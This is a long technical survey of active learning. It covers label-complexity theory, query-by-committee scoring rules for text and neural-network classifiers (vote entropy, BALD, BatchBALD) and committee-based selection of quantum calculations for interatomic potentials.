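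*Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) studies planes that need not pass through the origin, with items drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Such a plane may leave only a small share p of the items on one side. A learner limited to real items from a pool cannot achieve low label complexity in general. A learner that can construct items, and accepts an error within a constant factor of the best, needs about min(1/p, 1/ε) + d · polylog(1/ε) labels, where polylog is a power of the logarithm. The first term is again the number of labels needed to find a member of the smaller class.

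### The worst arrangement of items

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, identified what these hard cases share. Take a central rule and a set of items such that, for each item, some other rule in the class differs from the central rule on that item and on no other item in the set. Within the set, only that item's label can distinguish the two rules. The star number s is the size of the largest such set. It is 2 for cutoffs, about 2/w for intervals covering at least a share w of the list, and infinite for intervals of any width and for linear separators in two or more dimensions.

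In the realizable case, exponential savings are possible for every distribution of items exactly when the star number s is finite. About s · log(1/ε) labels are then always enough, whereas with an infinite star number some distribution requires at least the order of 1/ε. Linear separators have an infinite star number. Their disagreement coefficient θ is still only about 2.5√d when items are spread evenly over the sphere, because that distribution rules out the hard arrangements. Hanneke and Yang also proved that nearly every complexity measure in the earlier literature, including the disagreement coefficient, equals the star number when maximized over all distributions.

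Even when the star number is infinite, active learning can still save labels on any particular problem. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) develops a way to convert passive learning algorithms into active ones that need fewer labels in the noise-free case. This is compatible with the worst-case result because when the savings begin depends on the right rule. For an interval of width w, they begin after the learner finds the first acceptable item, and that search can be arbitrarily long because w can be arbitrarily small.

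*A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv, 2014) gives another way to estimate θ. It uses the smallest subset of m randomly drawn, labeled items that leaves the same version space as all m. For cutoffs, two items are enough: the highest unacceptable one and the lowest acceptable one. An item's label is needed only if the other m − 1 labels leave it in dispute, and every such item must belong to the subset. If the subset has k members, a fresh item is therefore in dispute with probability about k/m. For cutoffs this is 2/m, in line with the direct count above. In the interval problem, the subset contains all m items until the first acceptable item appears, so every label is needed until then. The paper proves that θ is at most the larger of 512 and 16 times the likely subset size. The constant is loose, since cutoffs have θ = 2,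 but the subset size can be computed from actual data.

### When labels can be wrong

CAL is as vulnerable to a single wrong label as bisection and the 1992 algorithm. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford addressed this in 2006 with A², short for "agnostic active". A² keeps an upper and a lower confidence limit on each rule's error, and removes a rule only when its lower limit is above another rule's upper limit. In the version that Hanneke analyzes, the limits are the measured error plus or minus

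1/m + √( (ln(4/δ) + d ln(2em/d)) / m )

where m is the number of labels from the current region. For cutoffs with 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 11.5 percentage points. A rule must therefore appear 23 points worse than a competitor before A² removes it.

Requesting labels only in the disagreement region magnifies the differences between rules' error rates. If two rules have overall error rates one percentage point apart and the region covers 4% of the items, their error rates inside it are 25 points apart. Each time the region's probability halves, A² starts a fresh sample in the smaller region, where the differences are at least twice as large.

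In 2007, Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni proposed a different algorithm, which trains two rules for each new item, one forced to mark it acceptable and the other forced to mark it unacceptable. Both rules must also match every label inferred so far. If one rule makes many more errors than the other, the algorithm infers the better rule's label. Otherwise, it requests the label from the expert. Because an inferred label may differ from the one the expert would have given, the algorithm uses it only as a constraint and never counts it as evidence from the expert.

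Let ν be the error rate of the best rule in the class and ε the tolerated excess over ν. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bounds on the number of labels are:

- passive learning: d · (ν/ε² + 1/ε)
- A², as Hanneke proved: θ² · d · (ν²/ε² + log(1/ε))
- Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni: θ · d · (ν²/ε² + log²(1/ε))

At high accuracy, the terms with ε² dominate, so the 2007 algorithm needs about θν times as many labels as passive learning, and A² needs about θ²ν times as many. For linear separators in 100 dimensions, θ is about 25. If the best rule has 1% error, the first factor is 0.25, a fourfold saving, but the second is about 6, so the bound for A² shows no saving. At 10% error, neither bound shows a saving. Both algorithms are also guaranteed never to do much worse than passive learning.

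### How much noise costs

Noise makes some of these labels unavoidable for any active learner, as Kääriäinen proved in 2006. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford later sharpened the lower bound to the order of d · ν²/ε² labels. If the best rule errs on 5% of items, ν²/ε² is 100 when the learner may err on 5.5% and 10,000 when it may err on only 5.05%.

A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a share 2ν of the items have labels that are close to coin flips, "acceptable" with probability 1/2 + γ or 1/2 − γ, and all other labels are reliable. Even the best rule is wrong on nearly half of the difficult items, so its error is about ν. Choosing the wrong answer for them adds 2γ errors per difficult item, or 4γν overall. To keep the excess error below ε, the learner has to detect a bias γ of about ε/(4ν), which takes on the order of 1/γ², or ν²/ε², labels of difficult items. A passive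 learner needs just as many of these labels, but only a share 2ν of its random labels come from difficult items, so it needs on the order of ν/ε² labels in total. In this case, active learning can reduce the number of labels to about a fraction ν of what passive learning needs, but no further.

The upper bounds above fall short of this by a factor of θ or θ². Hanneke's 2025 theorem removes that factor from the leading term for every class. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification*, a paper of which Hanneke is a co-author, state the two bounds side by side:

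active: Õ( d · ν²/ε² + d/ε )

passive: Θ̃( d · ν/ε² )

The tildes mean that logarithmic factors are omitted. The comparison applies when ε is much smaller than ν, and ν is much smaller than 1. It holds for any star number, so it covers intervals and all linear separators. With d = 10, ν = 5% and ε = 0.5%, the active bound is about 3,000 labels and the passive bound is 20,000. As ε shrinks, the ratio of the passive bound to the active one approaches 1/ν, which is 20 here. If the best rule errs on 30% of items, the ratio cannot exceed about three. The d/ε term in the active bound is also far larger than the log(1/ε) labels that easy noise-free problems require.

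### Noise that is spread evenly

These limits are for the worst kind of noise. Suppose one expert gives the wrong label 10% of the time on every item, while another is always right on 80% of items and barely better than chance on the rest. Both are wrong about 10% of the time, but learning from them can take very different numbers of labels. The first expert satisfies bounded noise, which means that every label is right with probability at least 1 − β, for some β below one half. If one rule in the class also gives the most likely label for every item, Hanneke and Yang show that about s/(1 − 2β)² labels are enough when the star number s is finite, apart from logarithmic factors. The factor 1/(1 − 2β)² is 1.6 for an expert who is right 90% of the time on every item, and 25 for one who is right 60% of the time. The number of labels still grows only with a power of log(1/ε). With the expert who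 is barely better than chance on some items, it can be close to the worst case of ν²/ε².

Tsybakov's noise condition lies between these extremes. Let η(x) be the probability that item x receives the label "acceptable". The condition limits how many items are close to a coin flip:

P( |η(x) − 1/2| ≤ γ ) ≤ a′ · γ^(α/(1−α)) for every γ > 0

where a′ is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. A larger α means fewer such items. Passive learning needs on the order of (1/ε)^(2−α) labels, while Hanneke and Yang prove that active learning needs (1/ε)^(2−2α) if α is below one half. With α = 0.4 and ε = 1%, this is a sixfold saving before constants and logarithms. In this range, all classes with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels, so the shape of the disagreement region hardly matters.

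Another remedy is to let the final classifier abstain. Zhu and Nowak prove in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) that this restores the exponential savings, and that their classifier abstains only on items whose labels are close to a fair coin flip. Abstention also keeps the algorithm from using most of its labels on those items. Someone still has to decide how to handle the items on which the classifier abstains.

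### Giving every item a chance

All the algorithms so far depend on the class containing a good rule. Suppose a learner considers only cutoffs, but the list has a second group of acceptable items near the bottom. After a few labels higher up, every surviving cutoff marks the bottom of the list as unacceptable. CAL then records the items there as unacceptable without requesting their labels, so it never corrects its errors on the second group.

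*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) offers a safeguard. Its algorithm requests each item's label with a probability p, which is higher when the surviving rules' predictions are more spread out, and counts each labeled item 1/p times. An item with p = 0.1, for example, has a one in ten chance of being labeled and counts ten times if it is. Any rule's weighted error then equals its true error on average, as long as p never falls below some minimum above zero.

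In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the models disagreed on 100, and 45 of the 900 agreed answers were wrong. If an expert checks every disputed answer and each agreed one with probability 0.1, this takes about 190 checks. The expert finds 4.5 errors on average among the agreed answers, and each counts ten times, so the estimate averages 45, which is the correct number. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 20. Raising the probability to 0.5 reduces the standard deviation to about 7 but requires about 550 checks.

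This protects against a wrong class because the weights are valid even for rules outside the class. In the sorted list, some labels would come from the bottom, and by weighting them the learner would find that every cutoff has a high error rate. It could then switch to a richer class and reuse the labels it already has. Labels from CAL or A² can't be reused so freely, because items outside the disagreement region could never be selected.

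*Importance Weighted Active Learning* also extends the disagreement coefficient to losses that measure how wrong a prediction is. It replaces the probability of dispute with the average, over items, of the largest difference in loss between the best rule and any rule within distance r. If the rules are linear with bounded weights, the items are spread evenly over a sphere, and the loss is smooth with a slope between C₀ and C₁, then θ is at most (2C₁/C₀)√d, the same dependence on the dimension as before.

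### Requests on account of a few dissenting rules

The main criticism of disagreement-based algorithms is that they request too many labels. A single surviving rule that disagrees with the others is enough to put an item in dispute, however unlikely that rule is to be right. Zhang and Chaudhuri make this criticism in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) and attribute the high label requirement to a conservative query policy.

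On the sphere, the disputed band around the equator is about √d times wider than it needs to be, because an item near its edge is mislabeled only by the few planes that tilt in almost exactly its direction. Margin-based algorithms request labels only in a narrower band around the current plane. Without noise, A² needs on the order of d² · log(1/ε) labels to learn a linear separator in this setting, while CAL needs about d^1.5 and margin-based algorithms about d, both times a similar logarithm. In 100 dimensions these factors are 10,000, 1,000 and 100. The narrower band is safe only because the items are known to be spread evenly. If they were concentrated near the edges of the wider band, ignoring them could leave a large error.

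Zhang and Chaudhuri's alternative works for any class and distribution. It uses a confidence-rated predictor, which either labels an item or abstains, and keeps its error below a chosen limit whichever surviving rule is right. The algorithm requests labels only where the predictor abstains. With a limit of zero, the predictor must abstain throughout the disagreement region, where at least two surviving rules differ. With a small positive limit, it can label some items in that region, provided few errors could result. *Active Learning with Connections to Confidence-rated Prediction*, a review of these methods, describes the algorithm as more aggressive than the disagreement-based ones, with better label complexity.

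For some problems, the disagreement coefficient gives no useful bound. *Active Learning Using Smooth Relative Regret Approximations with Applications* (Ailon, Begleiter and Ezra, 2011) discusses two problems for which any known argument from the coefficient alone requires labels for the entire pool, even at moderate accuracy. One of them is ranking items from pairwise comparisons. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, and moving one item from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the order of 99 of them, or 2%. Moving a single item can reverse the order of any given pair, so the rankings within 2% of the best one include disagreements about every pair. The coefficient is then at least 50, and CAL would query nearly every pair whose order it could not infer from earlier answers. The paper's method avoids this by estimating how much worse each ranking is than a reference ranking, which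 takes far fewer comparisons.

### What changes with neural networks

Zhu notes that exponential savings usually appear only for relatively simple classes, such as linear classifiers, and under favorable noise. A large neural network, by contrast, can typically fit its training data whatever the labels are, so for any new item, one network that fits all the labels so far will mark it acceptable and another will mark it unacceptable. The disagreement region then contains every unlabeled item, θ takes its maximum value of 1/ε, and CAL requests every label. The VC dimension d is also so large that bounds proportional to it exceed the number of labels anyone could collect.

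The algorithms also require an exact search. CAL must determine whether any rule in the class fits the labels and gives a given answer for a new item, and the 2007 algorithm must find the rule with the fewest errors under its constraints. Training a network finds one good solution, but failing to find a network that disagrees doesn't prove that none exists. An inferred label may therefore be wrong even if some network in the class is always right. The bounds also assume that the items a model is later used on come from the same distribution as the stream, which isn't guaranteed once a network is deployed.

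In practice, researchers replace the full set of rules that fit the labels with a few trained networks. Training favors some solutions over others, so the networks agree on most items and researchers avoid requesting every label. But they lose the guarantee that made CAL safe, which is that it skips an item only when every rule that fits the labels gives the same answer. A committee of five networks can skip an item even when other rules that fit the labels would disagree with those five.

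## Text classifiers and neural networks: building a committee and scoring its disagreement

The 1992 algorithm draws its committee members at random from the rules that fit every label so far, which nobody can do for most classifiers in practical use. A classifier that outputs probabilities rarely contradicts a label outright, so there is no clear set of rules to draw from. Drawing a representative sample of neural networks takes too much computation for any network of useful size. Practitioners therefore had to find other ways to build a committee and decide how to score disagreement between members that output "70% likely" instead of yes or no.

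### Committees drawn from word counts

In 1995, Dagan and Engelson developed a method for part-of-speech tagging, the task of marking each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. The word "hand", for example, can be a noun or a verb. *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 2011; first published in 1999) extends the method and tests several versions of it.

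Their tagger uses counts from the labeled text to estimate how often each word takes each part of speech and how often one part of speech follows another. Suppose a word occurs four times, three of them as a noun. The best estimate of its noun probability is 0.75, but four occurrences are weak evidence. Each committee member therefore draws its own value from a normal distribution around the estimate p, with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N), where N is the number of occurrences. For p = 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.22 with four occurrences and 0.02 with 400. The members' values vary widely for rare words and hardly at all for common ones, and these differences lead to a label request only where they change the tag.

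Argamon-Engelson and Dagan score disagreement by letting each of the k members vote for its most likely tag. If V(c) members vote for tag c, then

vote entropy = −Σ_c (V(c)/k) · log₂(V(c)/k)

The disagreement score is zero when all committee members vote alike and largest when their votes are evenly spread. Dividing it by its largest possible value puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

The experiment used a million words of English that people had already tagged by hand, so the existing tags served as the oracle. Every method started with 1,000 labeled words. A tagger that learned from all the text in random order needed examples containing 98,000 ambiguous words to tag 92.6% of such words correctly. The committee methods needed 18,000 to 25,000, a four- to fivefold reduction. A committee of two, which requested a label whenever its members differed, did about as well as committees of five with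 hand-tuned settings.

After some training, the average vote entropy on the 0-to-1 scale was 0.66 for words the tagger got wrong and 0.25 for words it got right, so disagreement was a useful but imperfect sign of error. All the members used the same simple model of grammar, in which a word's tag depends only on the word itself and the tag before it. Training on the whole million words still left 6.5% of ambiguous words wrong. Where the right tag depends on something further back in the sentence, more labels would increase the members' agreement without correcting their errors.

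### From votes to probabilities

Vote entropy ignores how confident the members are. McCallum and Nigam, in *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, adapted query by committee in 1998 to sorting documents by topic, and replaced the votes with a measure that uses the members' probabilities. Nigam (2001), in *Using Unlabeled Data to Improve Text Classification*, gives the details. Let pₘ(y) be the probability that member m gives to answer y, and let p̄(y) be the average over all members, called the consensus. The score is the members' mean Kullback-Leibler divergence from the consensus:

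mean KL = (1/k) Σₘ Σ_y pₘ(y) · log₂( pₘ(y) / p̄(y) )

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, started from a different question: how much would an item's label reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters? Calculating this directly means updating the model for every candidate item and every possible answer. But the information that a label gives about the parameters equals the information that the parameters give about the label, and calculating the latter takes only predictions. With a committee standing in for the possible parameter settings, the formula is

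mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/k) Σₘ H(pₘ)

or the entropy of the consensus minus the average entropy of the members. Houlsby and colleagues named the rule BALD, for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement".

The two scores are the same quantity. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference turns the mean KL divergence into

(1/k) Σₘ Σ_y pₘ(y) log₂ pₘ(y) − Σ_y p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y)

because averaging pₘ(y) over the members gives p̄(y). The part before the minus sign is the members' average entropy with its sign reversed, and subtracting the rest adds the entropy of the consensus. The proof requires the consensus to be the members' average. If some members count for more than others, the same weights must appear in both places.

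### Three items, one label

Suppose four classifiers give the following probabilities of "yes" for three items, and the expert has time to label one.

| Item | Probabilities of "yes" | Vote entropy | Consensus entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 0 | 0.9997 | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.714 |
| C | 0.55, 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 0.007 |

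All values are in bits. Vote entropy ranks A last but ties B with C. Consensus entropy is nearly the same for all three because the average prediction is close to 50% in each case. Only mutual information scores B above the others. In B, each member is confident, and half of them must be wrong. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applied BALD to images of galaxies, describes this as confident disagreement.

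Each choice requires one label from the expert, but some labels provide much more information than others. If ties are broken at random, a label chosen by vote entropy yields 0.36 bits on average, and one chosen by consensus entropy yields 0.24. The expert would have to label at least 99 items like C to provide as much information as one item like B. In *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026), people took about 4.4 seconds to judge whether a word was positive or negative. At that pace, 99 labels take just over seven minutes. A specialist who needs ten minutes per item would take more than 16 hours.

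Argamon-Engelson and Dagan argue for using votes because a classifier only has to choose the likelier answer, and on C the members choose differently. But that choice has little effect on accuracy. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.55, changing the answer from "no" to "yes" raises accuracy on such items from 45% to 55%. If the probability is 0.95, as half the members predict for B, the same change raises accuracy from 5% to 95%.

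A label for A gives no evidence for one member over another, and if all four were wrong about the probability, none of the disagreement measures would detect the error.

### Disagreement about typical documents

A document with a high disagreement score can also be unlike anything else in the collection, in which case labeling it would help classify few others. McCallum and Nigam therefore multiplied each document's disagreement by its density, which measures how much its words overlap with those of all the other documents.

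Nigam tested this on newsgroup posts, starting with one labeled post per group. The committee had three members, drawn from a distribution based on word counts, and the classifier received one new label per round. To reach 51% accuracy, averaged over ten runs, it needed

- 30 labels with disagreement multiplied by density
- 40 labels with the largest disagreement in the pool
- 51 labels with disagreement measured on a stream of posts
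- 59 labels with random selection

The density-weighted rule needed about half as many labels as random selection. Of the 29 labels saved, 8 came from using disagreement on a stream, 11 more from searching the whole pool, and the last 10 from weighting by density. The first posts it selected were usually lists of frequently asked questions, which cover a newsgroup's whole subject, and it favored long posts in general. A long post gives the classifier information about more words, but it may take longer to read, so the saving in the expert's time could be smaller than the saving in labels.

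Nigam calls the gain modest compared with the gains in earlier text studies, such as Lewis and Gale's, and attributes the difference to the rare positive classes in those studies, which make random selection a weak baseline.

### Committees for any learning method

Drawing members from a distribution over word counts works only for models built on counts. In *Query Learning Strategies using Boosting and Bagging*, Abe and Mamitsuka (1998) proposed two methods that turn almost any learning algorithm into a committee. Bagging trains each member on a random sample of the labeled items, drawn with replacement, so some items appear more than once in a member's sample and others don't appear at all. Boosting trains the members in sequence and gives extra weight to items that earlier members got wrong. Abe and Mamitsuka queried the items with the smallest margin, the gap in votes between the most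 popular answer and the runner-up.

With few labels, such committees may agree too much to be useful. Melville and Mooney (2004), in *Diverse Ensembles for Active Learning*, force the members apart with a method named Decorate:

1. Train one classifier on the labeled items.
2. Invent artificial items that resemble the real ones statistically, and label them so as to contradict the current committee's predictions.
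3. Train a new classifier on the real and artificial items together.
4. Keep it only if the committee's error on the real labeled items does not rise. Return to step 2 until there are 15 members or 50 attempts.

Melville and Mooney compared the methods on 15 standard data sets, using decision trees as committee members. Their target was the error rate that Decorate reached late in training on randomly chosen examples. Choosing examples by the committee's disagreement required 78% as many labels on average as choosing them randomly. The results varied widely, from 144 labels instead of 492 on a soybean disease data set to 39 instead of 30 on a breast cancer data set.

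On 8 of the 15 data sets, bagging committees needed more labels than this random baseline or never reached the target. This was true of boosting committees on 10. Poor selection of items may explain only part of this, because the baseline used Decorate's own ensemble, which tends to be more accurate than bagging or boosting when labels are few.

Melville and Mooney also compared margins, based on the committee's average probabilities, with mutual information, which they call Jensen-Shannon divergence. Selecting by mutual information required 83% as many labels as the baseline, while selecting by margins required 78%. Margins also reduced error more on 11 of the 15 data sets. They suggest that selecting by margins concentrates labels near the boundary between answers, while selecting by mutual information also uses labels to improve the probability estimates. Mutual information is the better-justified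 score, but margins can be more accurate in practice, at least when only the final answer counts.

Committee size seems to matter less than how the members are made. Nigam found in initial experiments that size had little effect, and Argamon-Engelson and Dagan got good results with two members. Two members' votes can only match or differ, so vote entropy can't rank the items they disagree on, but a measure that uses their probabilities can.

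### Neural networks as committees

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same labels from different random starting weights, so their predictions differ. *Active learning for photonic crystals* (2026) describes deep ensembles as a strong baseline for estimating uncertainty, and uses the variance of the networks' predictions as the score. The drawback is that every round of labeling requires retraining all the networks.

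Monte Carlo dropout builds a committee from a single trained network. Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each pass during training. If it stays on during prediction, repeated passes give different answers, and the passes can serve as the committee. *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?* (2026) describes a 2017 comparison in which active learning worked better with Bayesian convolutional networks, which provide uncertainty estimates, than with conventional ones. But the passes share one set of trained weights, which may limit how much they can differ. According to *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection* (2025), Beluch and colleagues found that ensembles of separately trained networks gave better uncertainty estimates than dropout.

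### Batches full of near-duplicates

Retraining a large network after every label takes too long and wastes the expert's time. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, give the example of commissioning a medical specialist to label one MRI scan, waiting for the model to retrain, and then commissioning another for the next scan. Most systems therefore request labels in batches. The simplest way is to take the highest-scoring items, but this can fill a batch with near-duplicates, because they get similar scores.

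Kirsch and colleagues showed the problem on a version of the MNIST digits that contained each image three times, with slight noise added. Choosing the ten images with the highest BALD scores in each round did worse than choosing ten at random.

Their remedy, BatchBALD, scores a batch as a whole. It measures the information that all the labels together give about the model:

H(y₁, …, y_b) − (1/k) Σₘ Σᵢ Hₘ(yᵢ)

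where b is the batch size and Hₘ(yᵢ) is the entropy of member m's prediction for item i. For item B above, adding the scores of two copies gives 1.43 bits, but the joint score is only 0.88. The second copy contributes 0.17 bits, because the first label has already done most to show which pair of members is right. An equally disputed item that divides the four members into different pairs would contribute the full 0.71. The algorithm builds the batch one item at a time, always adding the item that raises the joint score most.

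On ordinary MNIST with batches of ten, BatchBALD reached 95% accuracy after a median of 200 labels, compared with 250 when each batch was the ten images with the highest individual scores. But the computation grows quickly with batch size. Ten images with ten possible digits each have ten billion label combinations, so Kirsch and colleagues calculated the joint entropy exactly only for about the first four items and estimated it by sampling after that. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021) notes that BatchBALD rarely scales to batches of more than five to ten items.

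*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) points out that BatchBALD can also select duplicates when labels look noisy. One copy of item C is worth 0.0072 bits and a second adds 0.0071, because the members predict that the answers will be almost random. If the expert always gives the same answer to the same item, the second copy would add nothing.

*Stochastic Batch Acquisition* proposes drawing the batch at random, with high-scoring items more likely to be chosen. This remedy takes much less computation, and with a tuned setting it outperformed BatchBALD. It also restores some of the randomness that kept the 1992 algorithm from repeatedly querying one small region.

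### Committees against random selection and single models

A method that works on a few data sets may not work on a new one. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) tested how dependable the gains are. They used three text classifiers, a support vector machine and two types of neural network, on four data sets: movie reviews, product reviews, questions sorted by topic, and statements sorted into objective and subjective. Each selection rule started from the same randomly chosen labeled examples as the baseline, and they compared accuracy when 10% and 20% of the pool was labeled.

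Across all the rules, active learning beat random selection in 60.9% of cases. Their results break down as follows:

| Selection rule | Cases better than random |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty of a single model | 17 of 24 |
| Ten-member bagged committee | 12 of 24 |
| BALD with dropout, neural networks only | 10 of 16 |

The committee won only about half the time, although it required training ten models per round. It won all six cases on objective and subjective statements but only one of six on movie reviews. At least one rule beat random selection in three-quarters of the settings, but the winning rule varied, and a practitioner has to choose before seeing the results. Checking that choice requires labeling a large random sample, which active learning is meant to avoid.

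All the rules gave consistent gains in marking names of people, places and organizations in news text, and the committee's gains were about one percentage point or less. Lowell and colleagues left the committee out on a larger collection for the same task because training it was impractical.

*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) reports smaller differences between the same kinds of rule. After the final round of labeling, accuracy was 61.9% with random selection, 62.8% with BALD and 63.1% with BatchBALD. Two rules that use only a single model's probabilities both reached 63.4%, so the extra predictions BALD and BatchBALD make for each item did not lead to better choices in this comparison. BADGE, which looks for items that are both uncertain and different from one another, had the highest accuracy at 64.6%. It had already reached 63.1% after three-quarters of the rounds,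 above random selection's final accuracy.

### Labels that outlive the model

Labeled data often stays in use long after a better model has replaced the one that selected it. Lowell and colleagues simulated this by selecting data with one type of classifier and training another type on it. The second classifier did better than it would have with randomly selected data in only 37.5% of cases. In one of the worst cases, a convolutional network for classifying product reviews reached 65.2% accuracy when a committee of another type of network selected its training data, compared with 74.1% when the same number of reviews were selected at random. The committee had chosen reviews that its own members disagreed on, so the convolutional network was trained on an unrepresentative sample.

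The risk is smaller when the models are similar. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that data selected for labeling with one pretrained language model was generally safe to use with another, though the gains can still disappear or become losses when the models generalize differently. Anyone who expects to change models has a reason to label some randomly chosen items as well.

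### A checker that does a different job

In ensembles and dropout, every member learns the same task from the same labels, so all of them may make the same confident mistake. Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Generative Verification*, address this for object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object in an image and names it. They add a separate model that receives only the pixels inside a box, not the detector's confidence, and generates a label for them several times. Images score highest when the detector is confident in its label and the separate model repeatedly generates a different one.

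On MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the method outperformed selection by ensembles, dropout and single-model uncertainty. It gained about one point per round on a 100-point measure of detection accuracy, and the advantage was largest in the early rounds, when confident errors were most common. On another collection, methods that select for variety overtook it in later rounds. The separate model can only check boxes that the detector has drawn, so an object the detector misses completely does nothing to bring the image to an expert's attention.

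## Simulating atoms: committees that decide which quantum calculations to run

Chemists and materials scientists routinely use query by committee to build models of how atoms move. To simulate a liquid or a crystal, a computer calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny distance and repeats. Simulating one nanosecond takes two million steps of half a femtosecond each. Density functional theory (DFT), which approximately solves the equations of quantum mechanics, gives accurate forces but is very slow. Simulations that use it at every step typically cover hundreds of atoms for about 100 picoseconds, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues note in *DP-GEN* (2019).

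A neural network trained on DFT results can replace most of these calculations. Such a network, called an interatomic potential, predicts the energy of a configuration (an arrangement of atoms). The forces follow from how the energy changes as each atom moves. The oracle is a DFT calculation, and the label for a configuration of 64 water molecules contains one energy and 576 force components.

Repeating a DFT calculation gives the same answer up to a small numerical tolerance, so if a committee does worse than random selection, the cause is the committee or the acquisition rule rather than noisy labels. DFT can still be consistently wrong. Removing one atom from a copper crystal takes 1.29 electronvolts (eV) according to experiments, 1.02 eV according to DFT and 0.99 eV according to the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on DFT. Committee disagreement can't reveal the gap between DFT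 and experiment, because every member learns from the same calculations.

### Exploring, labeling and retraining

Zhang and colleagues' software, DP-GEN, does not need an existing pool of configurations. It generates them as it goes:

1. Train several networks, four in their copper example, on the same labeled configurations from different random starting weights.
2. Use the trained potential to run simulations at various temperatures and pressures, and save configurations along the way.
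3. For each saved configuration, measure how much the networks' predicted forces differ on each atom, and keep the largest value.
4. Run DFT on a random selection of the configurations whose value lies between a lower and an upper limit. Add the results to the training set and return to step 1.

The disagreement measure is a standard deviation:

ε = max over atoms i of √( (1/k) Σₘ ‖Fₘ,ᵢ − F̄ᵢ‖² )

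where k is the number of networks, Fₘ,ᵢ is the force that network m predicts on atom i, and F̄ᵢ is the average prediction. For copper, the limits were 0.05 and 0.20 eV per angstrom (eV/Å). If four networks predict 1.00, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.25 eV/Å along one direction and agree on everything else, ε is 0.09 and the configuration qualifies. DP-GEN compares forces because each belongs to a single atom, so one badly predicted atom stands out. In the total energy, its effect can be hard to see.

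Below the lower limit, the networks agree closely enough that DP-GEN treats their prediction as accurate. DP-GEN needs the upper limit because early, poorly trained networks can steer a simulation into arrangements that would never occur, such as two atoms almost on top of each other. Baum and Lang had a similar problem with their blended characters. DFT will often return an answer for such a configuration, but the label would be wasted because a better potential would not lead the simulation there again. A realistic but unfamiliar configuration may also exceed the upper limit, and DP-GEN will not label it unless the networks agree more closely on it after further training.

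For copper, DP-GEN ran for 48 rounds, explored 25 million configurations and labeled 7,646 of them, or 0.03%. That percentage doesn't show how much the committee helped, because the simulations saved a configuration every 0.02 picoseconds. Consecutive configurations are therefore very similar, and 7,646 chosen at random might also have worked well. Zhang and colleagues compared their potential with DFT, experiments and an older empirical model, but not with a network trained on randomly selected data.

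*Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than seventy studies and reports that committees typically have three to eight members. The basic design has changed little. *Data-Efficient and Fast Machine Learning Molecular Dynamics* (2026) again uses four networks and labels configurations whose force deviation falls within a set range.

### Water from 814 calculations

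Schran, Brezina and Marsalek (2020), in *Committee neural network potentials control generalization errors and enable active learning*, built a potential for water with a committee of eight networks. Each network started from different weights and was trained on a random 90% of the training data. The first round used 20 random configurations from a quantum simulation of liquid water at 300 kelvin. In each later round, the committee scored 5,000 candidates from the same simulation, and the ten with the highest average force disagreement joined the training set. After ten rounds, the set contained 111 configurations, and the committee disagreed only slightly more on new selections than on the other candidates.

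The researchers then used this committee to simulate conditions it had not been trained on. In a slab of water, the committee members disagreed most about the outermost atoms, whose surroundings were missing from the training data. Over three more generations, the researchers added about 700 configurations from hotter and more compressed water, two forms of ice, and the surface. They also included simulations that treat the atomic nuclei as quantum particles. To keep these simulations realistic, they added an energy penalty that pushed the atoms back whenever disagreement rose above a threshold.

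The final committee, trained on 814 configurations, covered all these conditions. On 8,000 new configurations, its typical force error was 40 meV/Å (thousandths of an eV/Å) with ordinary nuclei and 52 meV/Å with quantum nuclei. These test configurations came from the committee's own simulations, so they could not include configurations that those simulations should have reached but didn't. However, its simulations of liquid water at 300 kelvin also closely matched independent quantum simulations.

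The 814 calculations exclude most of those in the initial quantum simulation, which lasted 300 picoseconds and needed new forces at every step. The later generations show the saving more clearly because they extended the potential to ice and the water surface without any new quantum simulations. Some of the accuracy also came from averaging the networks' predictions. In the first generation, individual networks had an average force error of 48 meV/Å, compared with 42 meV/Å for the committee.

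### A tenth of the data for organic molecules

In *Less is more*, Smith, Nebgen and colleagues (2018) used a committee to reduce the training data needed for ANI, a family of potentials for organic molecules made of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. The original ANI-1 potential was trained on 22 million configurations of 57,000 small molecules. With a committee of five networks selecting the data, a new version matched ANI-1 using about 10% as many configurations. The final version, ANI-1x, was trained on 5.5 million configurations and was much more accurate.

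Disagreement explains only part of these savings. Between two of the intermediate versions, Smith and colleagues added amino acids, pairs of molecules and other new types of structure to the search, and errors on the corresponding tests fell sharply. They also chose the starting data by comparing predictions with ANI-1 energies already calculated with DFT, so the method saved fewer quantum calculations than the reduction in training data suggests.

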